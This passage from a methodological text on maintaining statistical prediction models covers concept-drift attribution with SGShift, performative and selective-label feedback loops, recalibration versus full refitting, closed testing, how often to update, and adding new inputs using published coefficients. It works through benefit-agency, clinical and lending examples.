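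Two more experiments by Cai and colleagues show how the result can help in choosing a fix. In the first, they trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under. Its accuracy on the general population was 66%, and the method attributed most of the loss to people unlike any in the training data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the second, the training data included all ages but had too many young people. More of the loss now came from kinds of people present in both datasets, so the researchers gave more weight to the older people already in the training data. This raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

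A large P(Y|X) part shows that neither of these repairs will be enough, but it does not identify whether the cause is a new law, a new form or an omitted factor. An average can also hide a serious performance loss in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that first looks for subgroups with a large performance loss, then tests whether a shift involving only a few inputs could explain it. The method flags any explanation that the test does not reject, so it may flag many wrong ones when there are few cases.

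### Finding the inputs behind a change in P(Y|X)

When a model has dozens of inputs, the analyst may want a short list of those whose relation to the outcome has changed. SGShift, which Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose for this purpose, keeps the old model and adds a correction:

new log-odds = old log-odds + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

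The method chooses the δs to minimize the prediction error on new cases plus a penalty, λ(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₖ|). The penalty sets a δ to exactly zero unless that input's correction improves the predictions enough. A larger λ gives a shorter list of changed coefficients.

One could instead fit a second model to the new data and subtract the old coefficients from the new ones. For two ordinary logistic regressions, this gives the same answer as SGShift without its penalty, because each new coefficient is the old one plus its correction. But sampling error would make all the differences non-zero, even if only one relation had changed. SGShift's penalty removes most of these small, accidental differences. When the old model is more complicated, such as a set of decision trees, SGShift also avoids relearning the whole relation from a few new cases.

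Lyu and colleagues tested this on three health datasets whose outcomes they had altered, so they knew which inputs had changed. When a few inputs had changed and the model differed in type from the one that generated the outcomes, SGShift ranked the changed inputs above the others with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86. A method based on the difference between two separately trained models scored 0.69 to 0.80. SGShift's advantage disappeared on one dataset when more than 60% of the inputs had changed.

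A stricter version reached 0.86 to 0.97 in the first of these tests. It creates a synthetic copy of each input that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no further link to the outcome. It flags an input only if the input's correction is clearly larger than its copy's. On one dataset, it found over half of the changed inputs with 100 new cases and over 85% with 500, while wrongly flagging 5% of the unchanged ones.

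They also applied the method to real records of COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant. The largest correction reduced the weight of respiratory failure in predicting hospital admission, which fits other evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. But the patient data are a weaker test than the simulations, because nobody knows every relation that changed.

The method identifies which predictive relations changed, but the cause may lie elsewhere. After the retraining law, it would list tenure, even though tenure's effect was still 0.4 weeks per year and only its link with outdated skills had weakened. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* calls this confounder drift. The agency would still have to work out why tenure was listed.

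### When the model's decisions change the outcome

Sometimes the model itself causes the drift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They note that people usually respond to the resulting drift as they would to any other, by retraining the model.

Suppose 60% of high-risk claimants would exhaust their benefit without help, compared with 20% of low-risk claimants. The agency sends everyone with a predicted risk above 50% on a course, which cuts the risk of high-risk claimants to 15%. At the end of each year, it refits the model on that year's outcomes.

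| Year | Prediction for high-risk claimants | Sent on the course? | Share who exhaust the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | No | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | 15% |

In the second year, the model ranks high-risk claimants below low-risk ones, so the agency stops helping the high-risk group. Each refit describes the previous year correctly but leads the agency to help the wrong claimants in the next.

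The same can happen in hospitals. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors may then prevent it with fluids and steroids. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* explains that a model for deciding whom to treat should predict a patient's risk without the treatment, and that a new model fitted to treated patients will underestimate this risk.

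Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show how acting on a model's predictions can distort a single coefficient when the model is updated. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take high-risk patients off it. The data for the next model list these patients as taking the drug, because they were taking it when the score was calculated, but their outcomes reflect having stopped. The new model will therefore underestimate the drug's danger.

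They also prove that repeated refitting can either settle on one value or alternate between two forever, depending on how strongly people respond to the score. Suppose people receive help in proportion to their predicted risk, which lowers the observed risk to 60% − k × prediction. If k is 0.5, successive models predict 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and eventually settle at 40%. If k is 1, they alternate between 60% and 0%.

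Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes that follow from its own use, as the 40% prediction is. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model and examines when retraining can settle even though the model strongly influences its data. A stable prediction may still not be what the agency needs. The 40% is the risk with help, but to decide who needs help, the agency has to know the risk without help, which is 60%.

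The US has run almost exactly this kind of system since the 1990s, when a federal law required states to identify unemployed workers likely to exhaust their benefits and refer them to job-search services. *Predicting the Exhaustion of Unemployment Compensation* (Olsen, Kelso and colleagues, 2002) measured how much those services would distort a refitted model. The study used a Florida experiment that had randomly assigned some high-scoring claimants to a control group without the extra services. One model used this group's outcomes, while a "contaminated" model used those of high-scoring claimants who had been required to take part in the services. Both also used claimants whom the programme had not selected.

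When each model selected the top 25% of claimants, only 16.2% of all claimants were on both lists, so about a third of the claimants on each list were not on the other. Yet the contaminated model was almost as good at finding people who would exhaust their benefit without the services. Among the claimants it selected, 47.7% exhausted their benefit, compared with 48.9% for the other model.

This is reassuring for Florida, but neither model was very accurate. Even the uncontaminated one selected people whose exhaustion rate was only 7.6 percentage points above that of the rest, so there was little accuracy to lose. A more effective service or a more accurate model could cause much greater distortion.

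### When some outcomes are missing

Courts and lenders see outcomes only for the people they release or lend to, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this problem to verification bias in medicine, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test.

Suppose 100 loan applicants have the same poor credit record. Twenty have a firm job offer, which the loan officer knows about but the model's data omit, and 10% of those 20 would default. Of the other 80, 50% would default, so the default risk for the whole group is 42%. If the officer lends only to the 20, the loan records will show a default rate of 10%. A model refitted to those records will then predict a fairly low risk for applicants with poor credit, and a lender that relies on the model alone will accept all 100. Testing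 the new model on records of approved applicants will not reveal the error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests misrepresent how accurate lending models are for all applicants.

If the lender decides using only recorded inputs, this bias goes away, but there may be no outcomes at all for some kinds of applicant. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that refitting on accepted cases can then produce errors as large as the model's permitted range allows, even if the model doesn't influence anyone's behaviour. In their example, everyone would repay, and the model's only coefficient represents how much safer type A applicants are than type B. With complete data, the best coefficient would be zero. If the lender starts with any positive coefficient, it accepts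 only type A, sees that they all repay, and raises the coefficient to the maximum.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to record who received help and include it as an input. The analyst then predicts each person's outcome with help set to "no". In *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, Sullivan, Coffey and colleagues (2007) corrected for referrals in 18 of the 28 state and territorial agencies whose models they assessed. Another six agencies had supplied data on referrals, but the effect was not significant. They reported no correction for the remaining four.

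Recording who received help can correct the model only if some similar people did not receive it. If every claimant with a predicted risk above 50% goes on the course, the data contain no untreated high-risk claimants, and the model has to extrapolate from people at lower risk. The correction can also be wrong if caseworkers choose whom to help based on something they don't record, such as how motivated a claimant seems.

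A randomly chosen exempt group avoids both problems. Liley and colleagues suggest not calculating the score for these people, so that it cannot affect what happens to them. In the benefit example, 60% of the high-risk claimants in this group would still exhaust their benefit, which would show that the original model was right. Measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 high-risk claimants, all of whom go without the course. The course would have kept about 170 of them from exhausting their benefit. A lender can do the equivalent by approving some risky applicants at random and accepting the extra defaults. In a hospital, withholding an effective treatment in this way would usually be unethical.

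The third option is to model the untreated outcome, using an estimate of the treatment's effect from an earlier trial. If the course cuts the risk to 25% of its untreated level, an observed rate of 15% implies an untreated rate of 60%. Nobody has to go without help, but the result is sensitive to the estimate. If the true figure is 35% instead of 25%, the untreated rate is 43%, and if it is 20%, the untreated rate is 75%. The effect can also change after the trial, for the same reasons as any other coefficient.

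When no trial exists, analysts can use expert judgement or a range of possible outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment leaves it unknown whether they would have recovered. Its evaluation uses observed outcomes where they are certain and experts' opinions elsewhere, although these opinions may be wrong.

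Valdrighi and colleagues instead set a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and fit the model to guard against the worst case within those limits. In a simulated lending market, the results closely matched those of a model trained on every outcome. The guarantee becomes weaker as the lender refuses more people or knows less about them. Limits of 0% and 100% are always correct but uninformative, and narrower ones require knowledge that the lender's own records may not contain.

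## How much of the model should be re-estimated, and how often?

Once an agency has reliable outcome data, it must decide how many of the model's parameters to re-estimate. Re-estimating only the intercept requires little data but leaves any errors in the other coefficients. Refitting the whole model can correct any coefficient, but with few new cases it may replace a slightly outdated estimate with a much less accurate one.

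### From a new intercept to a full refit

Let L be the log-odds that the old logistic model gives a person, and let the model have p coefficients besides its intercept. From smallest to largest, the options are:

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers estimated | Drift it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | L | 0 | None |
| New intercept | a + L | 1 | Everyone's odds change by the same factor |
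| New intercept and slope | a + bL | 2 | All coefficients also grow or shrink in the same proportion |
| m selected coefficients | a + L + d₁x₁ + … + dₘxₘ | m + 1 | A few inputs change their relation to the outcome |
| Full refit | a + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ | p + 1 | Any change in the coefficients |

The same formulas work for a linear regression if L is the predicted value. An agency that monitors calibration already has the smaller corrections, because the calibration intercept is the a in the second row. Neither recalibration changes the order of cases (as long as b is positive), so the AUC stays the same.

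Suppose the benefit agency predicts whether claimants will exhaust their benefits from two yes-or-no inputs, long tenure and a shrinking industry. Each input multiplies the odds by 4, and a quarter of claimants fall into each of the four combinations. Suppose that one of two changes then happens. Either a recession doubles everyone's odds, or employers come to value experience so much that long tenure no longer affects the odds.

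| Last job | Old prediction | True rate, recession | True rate, employers' change | New intercept, employers' change | New intercept and slope, employers' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tenure, growing industry | 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 21% |
| Short tenure, shrinking industry | 50% | 67% | 50% | 32% | 34% |
| Long tenure, growing industry | 50% | 67% | 20% | 32% | 34% |
| Long tenure, shrinking industry | 80% | 89% | 50% | 65% | 51% |

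In the recession, adding ln 2 = 0.69 to the intercept corrects all four predictions. After the employers' change, a new intercept corrects the average prediction (35%), but each individual prediction is still off by 9 to 18 percentage points.

With a new slope of 0.49, an overall calibration check would look almost perfect, because half of the claimants now have a prediction of 34% and 35% of them exhaust their benefit. But that half includes people with a 20% risk and people with a 50% risk, so 34% is wrong for both groups. A new coefficient for tenure would correct all the predictions, and with the intercept it also requires estimating only two numbers.

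*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* reports both a recalibration and a full refit of a model that predicts the chance of having a baby through IVF. Recalibration on newer data multiplied every coefficient by about 0.75. The coefficient for ICSI, in which the clinic injects a single sperm into the egg, fell from 0.216 to 0.161 with recalibration and to −0.006 with a full refit. The coefficient for male infertility went from −0.101 to −0.075 with recalibration and to 0.051 with a refit. Some of these differences may be noise, but recalibration could not have reversed either sign, because it multiplied every coefficient by the same positive number.

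*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the general rule that an update removes errors up to its own level of detail, so a less detailed update leaves the finer errors in place. It also warns that the analyst must check the new model on fresh cases, because the errors the update was meant to correct disappear automatically in the cases used for the update.

### Bias and noise

An outdated coefficient causes bias because it is wrong in the same direction every time. Re-estimating it removes most of that bias but introduces noise from the new sample.

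In the retraining example, the right coefficient for tenure fell from 0.5 to 0.3 weeks per year, and the typical error was five weeks. Suppose the model also includes age and industry, whose coefficients are still right, and that all the inputs are independent. With 100 new claims, each number that the analyst re-estimates then adds about 5² / 100 = 0.25 to the average squared error of the predictions. Keeping an outdated number also has a cost:

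| Number | Added error if kept | Added error if re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept (average claims are 2 weeks shorter) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Coefficient for tenure | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coefficient for age | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coefficient for industry | 0 | 0.25 |

Re-estimating only the first two numbers works best, with an added error of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for a full refit and 1.25 for a new intercept alone. With only 40 new claims, each re-estimated number adds 0.625 to the error, so the full refit (2.5) is worse than the new intercept (1.6). The full refit and the new intercept have equal error at 75 claims. If the model had 20 more inputs with unchanged coefficients, that point would rise to about 575 claims.

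*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, recommends recalibration when the old and new data differ little and a more extensive revision when they differ more. The example shows that the number of new cases matters just as much. The choice is difficult in practice because the agency doesn't know which coefficients have changed, or by how much.

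### The closed testing procedure

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a way to find the smallest update that fits the new data adequately. It compares a full refit with each simpler option in turn:

1. If the refit is not significantly better than the old model, keep the old model.
2. Otherwise, if the refit is not significantly better than a new intercept, change only the intercept.
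3. Otherwise, if the refit is not significantly better than a new intercept and slope, change those two. If it is better, adopt the refit.

Each comparison uses the likelihood-ratio statistic. This is twice the gap between the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each model makes the observed outcomes. The threshold depends on how many more numbers the refit estimates. After the employers' change, and ignoring random variation, the agency would get these results:

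| Refit compared with | Extra numbers | Threshold (5% level) | Statistic, 200 claims | Statistic, 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 | 7.8 | 42 | 10.4 |
| New intercept | 2 | 6.0 | 19 | 4.8 |
| New intercept and slope | 1 | 3.8 | 10 | – |

The procedure correctly selects the refit with 200 claims, but with 50 it stops at the second step and selects a new intercept, which leaves all four predictions wrong. The procedure may therefore select a small update only because there were too few cases to justify a larger one.

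Testing the options separately would raise the chance of an unnecessary update. In simulations where the old model was still right, the closed procedure updated it in 5% to 8% of samples. With five events (people with the outcome) per coefficient, routine refitting made the coefficients' average squared error 5 to 33 times as large. These simulations measure only the harm from noise, because there was no drift for a refit to correct.

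Vergouwe and colleagues also tried the procedure on three medical models. One predicted whether a prostate cancer was indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Of the original patients, 20% had an indolent cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men whose cancer was found through screening. The refitted model was far better than the old one, with a test statistic of 326, but the statistic for its advantage over changing only the intercept was 7.3, below the threshold of 14.1. The procedure therefore changed only the intercept, which multiplied everyone's odds of having an indolent cancer by about 13. A refit would have given overly extreme predictions, with an expected calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients.

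The procedure chose a full refit in the other two examples, which used data on 822 patients with brain injuries and 2,019 children with fever. After correction for overfitting, the refit raised the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85 in the first and from 0.76 to 0.77 in the second. With enough cases, a test can be statistically significant and lead to re-estimating every coefficient even when this improves the model very little.

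Waiting for a change to be statistically significant before re-estimating can also be a mistake. Detecting the change in the slope for tenure takes about 390 claims from each period, but re-estimating that slope improves predictions on average once there are more than 25 new claims. The test needs more data because it is designed to prevent unnecessary changes, not to minimize prediction error.

A penalized refit avoids an all-or-nothing choice. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, start from the recalibrated model and add a correction for every input. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula would be

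new log-odds = a + bL + d₁x₁ + … + dₚxₚ

with a penalty of λ(d₁² + … + dₚ²). If λ is zero, this is an ordinary refit, and as λ grows, the coefficients move back towards their recalibrated values. The analyst chooses λ by testing different values on cases held out from the fitting.

Researchers applied the method to a model for pregnancies that ultrasound could not locate, using 1,422 later patients from the original hospital and 873 from another. Closed testing selected a refit, and the penalty improved its calibration. There was little reason to keep the old coefficients, because they were estimated from only 197 women, 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy. There is more reason to keep old coefficients when they come from a large dataset, particularly if the new dataset is small.

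### Two studies with few new outcomes

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured how many new outcomes each kind of model update needs. They used five US school surveys from 2015 to 2023, covering 68,682 students, of whom 6,855 reported a suicide attempt in the past year. A logistic regression fitted to the 2015 survey estimated the probability of an attempt from 14 inputs, such as bullying, short sleep and alcohol use.

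The 2015 score ranked students almost equally well in every later survey, with an AUC between 0.852 and 0.860. Its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. The main error was in the predicted level of risk. In 2017, for example, the observed rate of attempts was 82.5% of the predicted rate.

The researchers then updated the score with between 250 and 4,000 students from each later survey and tested it on students from other sampling areas, repeating this 50 times. They called a result closely calibrated if the calibration intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. With 1,000 students per update, the methods met this standard in the following shares of repetitions:

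| Survey | Calibration intercept of the old score | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −0.27 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | −0.12 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 0.03 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | −0.15 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 students, a new intercept met the standard in 92% to 100% of repetitions. With 250 students, a typical sample contained only 19 to 27 attempts, and a refit had to estimate more than 30 coefficients from them. The refit lowered the AUC by about 0.04 and did worse than a new intercept in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

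The old score already met the standard in 2021, so by this measure an update could only do harm. Re-estimating the intercept on 1,000 students made the score fail the standard in 16% of repetitions. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found the same effect in a simulation with a constant event rate, where every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model unchanged.

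The percentages in the table are probably too favourable for an agency that makes a single update. In each repetition, Ma and colleagues made five updates on different samples and pooled the predictions, so some of the random errors cancelled out. By a rough calculation, the standard error of one intercept estimated from 1,000 students is between 0.12 and 0.18, depending on how much the survey's weights reduce the information in the sample. An intercept estimated that way would fall within 0.10 of the right value only about half the time. The pooling applied to all the methods, so it doesn't explain why a new intercept was more reliable than a refit.

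The result also depends on the kind of drift and on how the model is refitted. The slope hardly changed in these surveys, which favours an intercept correction. If a single input had lost its link with suicide attempts, a new intercept would not have corrected that error. The refits also started from scratch instead of from the 2015 coefficients.

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, found a similar pattern in English patients. They rebuilt a model that predicts death within five years of diagnosis, using 55,593 patients diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012, and tested it on patients diagnosed from then until the end of 2014. For each of the two regional tests, they refitted the model without that region's earlier patients.

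| Later patients | Number | Predicted survival | Observed survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 10,907 | 76% | 79% | 0.79 |
| London | 1,492 | 75% | 81% | 0.80 |
| North East | 235 | 75% | 75% | 0.79 |

The researchers compared a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, a refit on the later patients only, and a model that gave more weight to earlier patients who resembled the later ones. All four methods corrected the level of predicted risk, and they performed similarly with 10,907 patients. With the 235 patients from the North East, the refit had an AUC of 0.73 and a calibration slope of only 0.29 after correction for overfitting, while the weighted model had an AUC of 0.75 and a slope of 0.77. The original model needed no correction in that region, though the recalibrated models had slightly higher AUCs.

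Part of the error could have been avoided without data from later patients. When Elayan and colleagues used the same methods to adjust the model to the original patients diagnosed from 2010 onwards, the most recent group, the error in predicted survival for the later patients fell from 3 percentage points to less than 1. Survival had already been improving over the training period, and a model fitted to the whole period averaged over that improvement.

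### Calibration, accuracy and differences between groups

In both of these studies, recalibration was enough because the ranking had not deteriorated. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three random forests on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then followed the models from 2014 to 2023 while an automatic system recalibrated them. The data covered 1.74 million operations.

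An ADWIN detector monitored each model's calibration. After an alarm, a statistical test determined whether to keep the model, change its intercept, change its intercept and slope, or fit a flexible curve to its predictions. The system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, but never refitted any of them.

The updates kept calibration steady in all three models, but accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly at a fixed threshold, recovered only in the readmission model. Accuracy can mislead here because the thresholds were low. The mortality model flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 3.8%, and only 3.7% of the patients it flagged in the 2013 test data died. Nearly all its errors were false alarms, so a model can gain accuracy just by flagging fewer people. The readmission model regained its accuracy, but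 it flagged a smaller share of readmitted patients than it did initially.

The updates had mixed effects on differences in accuracy between groups. In the original pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The difference in accuracy between women and men grew in all three original models. Recalibration returned the difference almost to its starting level for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and had no effect on it for pneumonia.

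The gap in calibration between groups can be a misleading target. The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap narrowed even though predictions improved for neither group. Recalibration helped men more, which kept the gap from narrowing. Men had 91% of the operations, so a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflects the errors for men. To find out whether an update helped a smaller group, an agency has to measure calibration in that group before and after the change.

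### How often to update

The best interval between updates depends on how much of the model is re-estimated. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested this in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, using a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it through the next six years, which had about 456 transplants and 60 deaths per quarter. The table gives the calibration slope on later patients when each update used only the data since the previous one. Without any updates, the slope was 0.79.

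| Time between updates | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Closed testing | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 6 months | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 1 year | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Updating only the intercept cannot improve the slope, but it corrected the level of risk as mortality fell from 17.8% to 13.2%. Quarterly intercept updates lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, from 0.118 without updates to 0.113. Refitting the model quarterly left the score at 0.118 because each refit estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. Waiting two years to refit lowered the score to 0.114.

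Closed testing did not beat recalibration at any interval. With quarterly updates, it selected a full refit five times out of 24, and each bad refit became the starting point for the next test. But it halved the number of changes, which helps if a regulator must approve every new version.

An agency can also retrain whenever an alarm goes off, or adjust the model slightly after every outcome. Dasari compared these approaches in 3,933 runs with a logistic regression and a limit of 5, 10 or 20 full retrainings. One alarm went off when the recent error rate was high, and the other was ADWIN. The table gives average accuracy after drift began. In the first four rows, the model stayed fixed between retrainings.

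| Policy | Simulated data | Network intrusions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |
| Fixed schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Error-rate alarm | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| ADWIN alarm | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Continuous updates, no retraining | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

On simulated data, the fixed schedule beat both alarms by about nine points after sudden drift and by 10 to 16 points after gradual drift. The error-rate alarm did slightly better than the schedule when drift recurred, but that difference could be due to chance. With fast deployment, the error-rate alarm used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and had none left afterwards. ADWIN, the other alarm, often failed to respond. When the model already learned continuously, adding any of the three retraining policies changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

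The evidence from real data is weaker. The network and loan records were real, but the experimenter joined records from different periods and then added artificial drift. There were only three versions of each stream. On the loan data, continuous updating was only about one point better than a fixed schedule, compared with almost 12 points on the other two datasets.

The design also favoured the schedule because drift always began halfway through. At that point a fixed schedule still had about half its budget, but an alarm that had used up its budget could not trigger a refit. An agency that investigates an alarm before paying for a refit would waste fewer refits. With a yearly schedule, though, a law that takes effect just after a refit leaves the model outdated for almost a year.

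Slow deployment can also reduce the number of retrainings. In one set of runs, retraining was due every 500 cases, but training and deploying the model took 520. The system could not start a new retraining until the last had finished, so it skipped every other one and carried out about 10 of the planned 20.

These experiments differ most from the situation in most public agencies in how soon outcomes are known. In the experiments, every outcome was available immediately after the prediction, even for loans, which in reality take months or years to default. If the benefit agency learns each outcome a year late, a continuously updated model is trained in June 2027 on claims made in June 2026. The first complete outcomes under a law that took effect on 1 July 2026 would not be available until July 2027.

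## How is an input added to, or removed from, a model already in use?

All of these updates leave the model's list of inputs unchanged. If an omitted factor is causing the drift, the agency may do better to record that factor and add it to the model, but nearly all of its existing claims will lack the new input. Suppose it has 10,000 old claims with no measure of skills and 100 new ones with a skills test. Refitting on only the 100 new claims would discard the information the old ones provide about tenure, age and industry.

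### Counting the same effect twice

In the example of outdated skills, the published coefficient of 1.0 for tenure combined 0.4 for tenure itself with 0.6 for skills, which is 6 weeks per point on the skills index (γ) times 0.1 points per year of tenure (δ). Suppose the analyst estimates the 6 from the new claims and adds 6 × skills to the old formula. For two past claimants ten years apart in tenure and one point apart in skills, the extended formula predicts a difference of 10 + 6 = 16 weeks. The correct difference is 4 + 6 = 10 weeks, because the old tenure coefficient already included the 6 weeks for skills.

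Running the omitted-variable formula in reverse removes the overlap:

coefficient for tenure = 1.0 − γδ = 1.0 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.4

The δ here must describe the people whose data produced the published coefficient. The retraining law lowered δ to 0.02, and only the new claims record skills, so an analyst could easily use 0.02 by mistake and get 1.0 − 6 × 0.02 = 0.88. The table shows each formula's predictions under the new law, when claimants ten years apart in tenure differ by an average of 0.2 points in skills.

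| Formula | Average difference for ten more years |
|---|---|
| 1.0 × years (the old model) | 10 weeks |
| 1.0 × years + 6 × skills | 11.2 weeks |
| 0.88 × years + 6 × skills | 10 weeks |
| 0.4 × years + 6 × skills | 5.2 weeks (correct) |

With 0.88, the agency would pay for skills tests and still make the outdated model's average prediction at every length of tenure.

To find the old δ, the agency needs a record of both tenure and skills from before the law, such as a past survey of claimants. If it knows only that δ was between 0.05 and 0.15, the coefficient for tenure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. In that case, it would do better to estimate the new coefficient from the 100 new claims alone, which would give a standard error of about 0.08. In logistic regression, the reversed formula is only approximate because of non-collapsibility.

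### The old score as a single input

A simple way to reduce double counting is to treat the old model's whole score as one input:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds + c × new input

The analyst estimates only three numbers. A value of b below 1 removes some of the overlap, but it shrinks every old coefficient in the same proportion. If age is unrelated to skills, no single value of b works for the agency's model, because the coefficient for tenure should fall from 1.0 to 0.4 while the one for age should stay the same.

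*Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2016) compared this method with others on a prostate cancer calculator. Its developers had used data from about 3,600 men, but measurements of a promising blood marker were available for only 1,243 men at five other sites. The researchers added the marker using data from one site at a time and tested each updated calculator at the other four.

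| Method | Average AUC | Average calibration slope | Range of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old calculator, no marker | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Full refit with marker | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.42–1.08 |
| Old score plus marker | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.55–1.72 |
| Old and new records combined | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.66–0.93 |

The marker improved the ranking with every method. The old score plus the marker had the best average slope, but the range of slopes shows that it could be badly calibrated after an update at any one site.

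The last method estimates the missing marker values in the old records, then fits one model to the old and new records together. It did consistently well in simulations, and Nieboer and colleagues recommend it when the old records are available. But all the simulated patients came from one population. After the retraining law, estimates based on new claims would overstate how current past long-serving workers' skills were.

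A new input can also easily get credit for improvement that comes from re-estimating the old coefficients. Schuit, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found that the measured benefit of adding a blood test to a model for vein clots depended on whether they kept or re-estimated the old coefficients. In the agency's case, the outdated tenure model has a typical error of about 5.5 weeks under the new law. Refitting the tenure coefficient alone would lower the error to 5 weeks, and refitting the model with skills added lowers it to 4, so the skills test accounts for only one week of the 1.5-week improvement.

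### Published coefficients as a constraint

Chatterjee, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model Calibration Using Summary-Level Information*, developed a general version of the reversed formula. It needs the old model's coefficients but not its records. In effect, it works as follows:

1. Take a candidate for the full model, such as 0.4 for tenure and 6 for skills.
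2. Work out what coefficients a regression without skills would have if the candidate were true. This depends on how tenure and skills vary together.
3. Reject the candidate unless those coefficients match the published ones.
4. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one that makes the new records most probable.

For a logistic regression, the match in step 3 means that

average of x × (full model's probability − old model's probability) = 0

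for every old input x, and also for x = 1, which represents the intercept. The condition compares probabilities rather than coefficients, so it remains valid despite non-collapsibility, and the old model doesn't need to have the right shape. The full model does, and its coefficients must be the same in the old and new populations.

In the linear example, step 3 requires that the coefficient for tenure plus 0.1 times the coefficient for skills equals 1.0. The pairs 0.4 and 6, 0.7 and 3, and 1.0 and 0 all meet this requirement. To choose between them, we need to compare people who have the same tenure but different skills, which we can do only with the new records because the old ones don't include skills.

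Chatterjee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 new records, a very large outside dataset, and two inputs with a correlation of 0.3. Adding the published coefficients reduced the standard error for the input shared with the old model from 0.097 to 0.039, about as much as having six times as many new records would. The standard error for the new input stayed at 0.094. But when the old model had used a cruder measurement of the new input, the standard error fell from 0.090 to 0.040.

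They then lowered the correlation between the inputs to 0.1 in the outside population. The method, which still took the correlation from the new records, underestimated the shared input's coefficient by 0.085 (its true value was 0.4). This is the same mistake as using the wrong δ, for which the linear formula gives an error of 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.08. Only 42% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. A sample of inputs from the outside population, which did not need to include outcomes, removed nearly all of the bias.

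The researchers also applied the method to breast cancer. They had breast density measurements for 1,217 women with cancer and 1,610 without. They also had published coefficients from a consortium's data on about 27,000 women, which did not include breast density.

| Input | Coefficient, smaller study alone | Coefficient, with the consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density | 0.430 (standard error 0.044) | 0.441 (0.047) |
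| Each close relative with breast cancer | 0.648 (0.090) | 0.297 (0.033) |

The consortium did not make the estimate for density more precise. The coefficient for relatives fell by more than half, probably because family history really was a weaker predictor in the consortium's population. That coefficient's smaller standard error is therefore reassuring only if the model will be used for women like those in the consortium.

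### Shrinking towards the old coefficients

A constraint forces the new model to agree exactly with the old coefficients. Van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, use a penalty instead, choosing the coefficients that minimize

sum of squared errors on new records + λ × sum of (new coefficient − old coefficient)²

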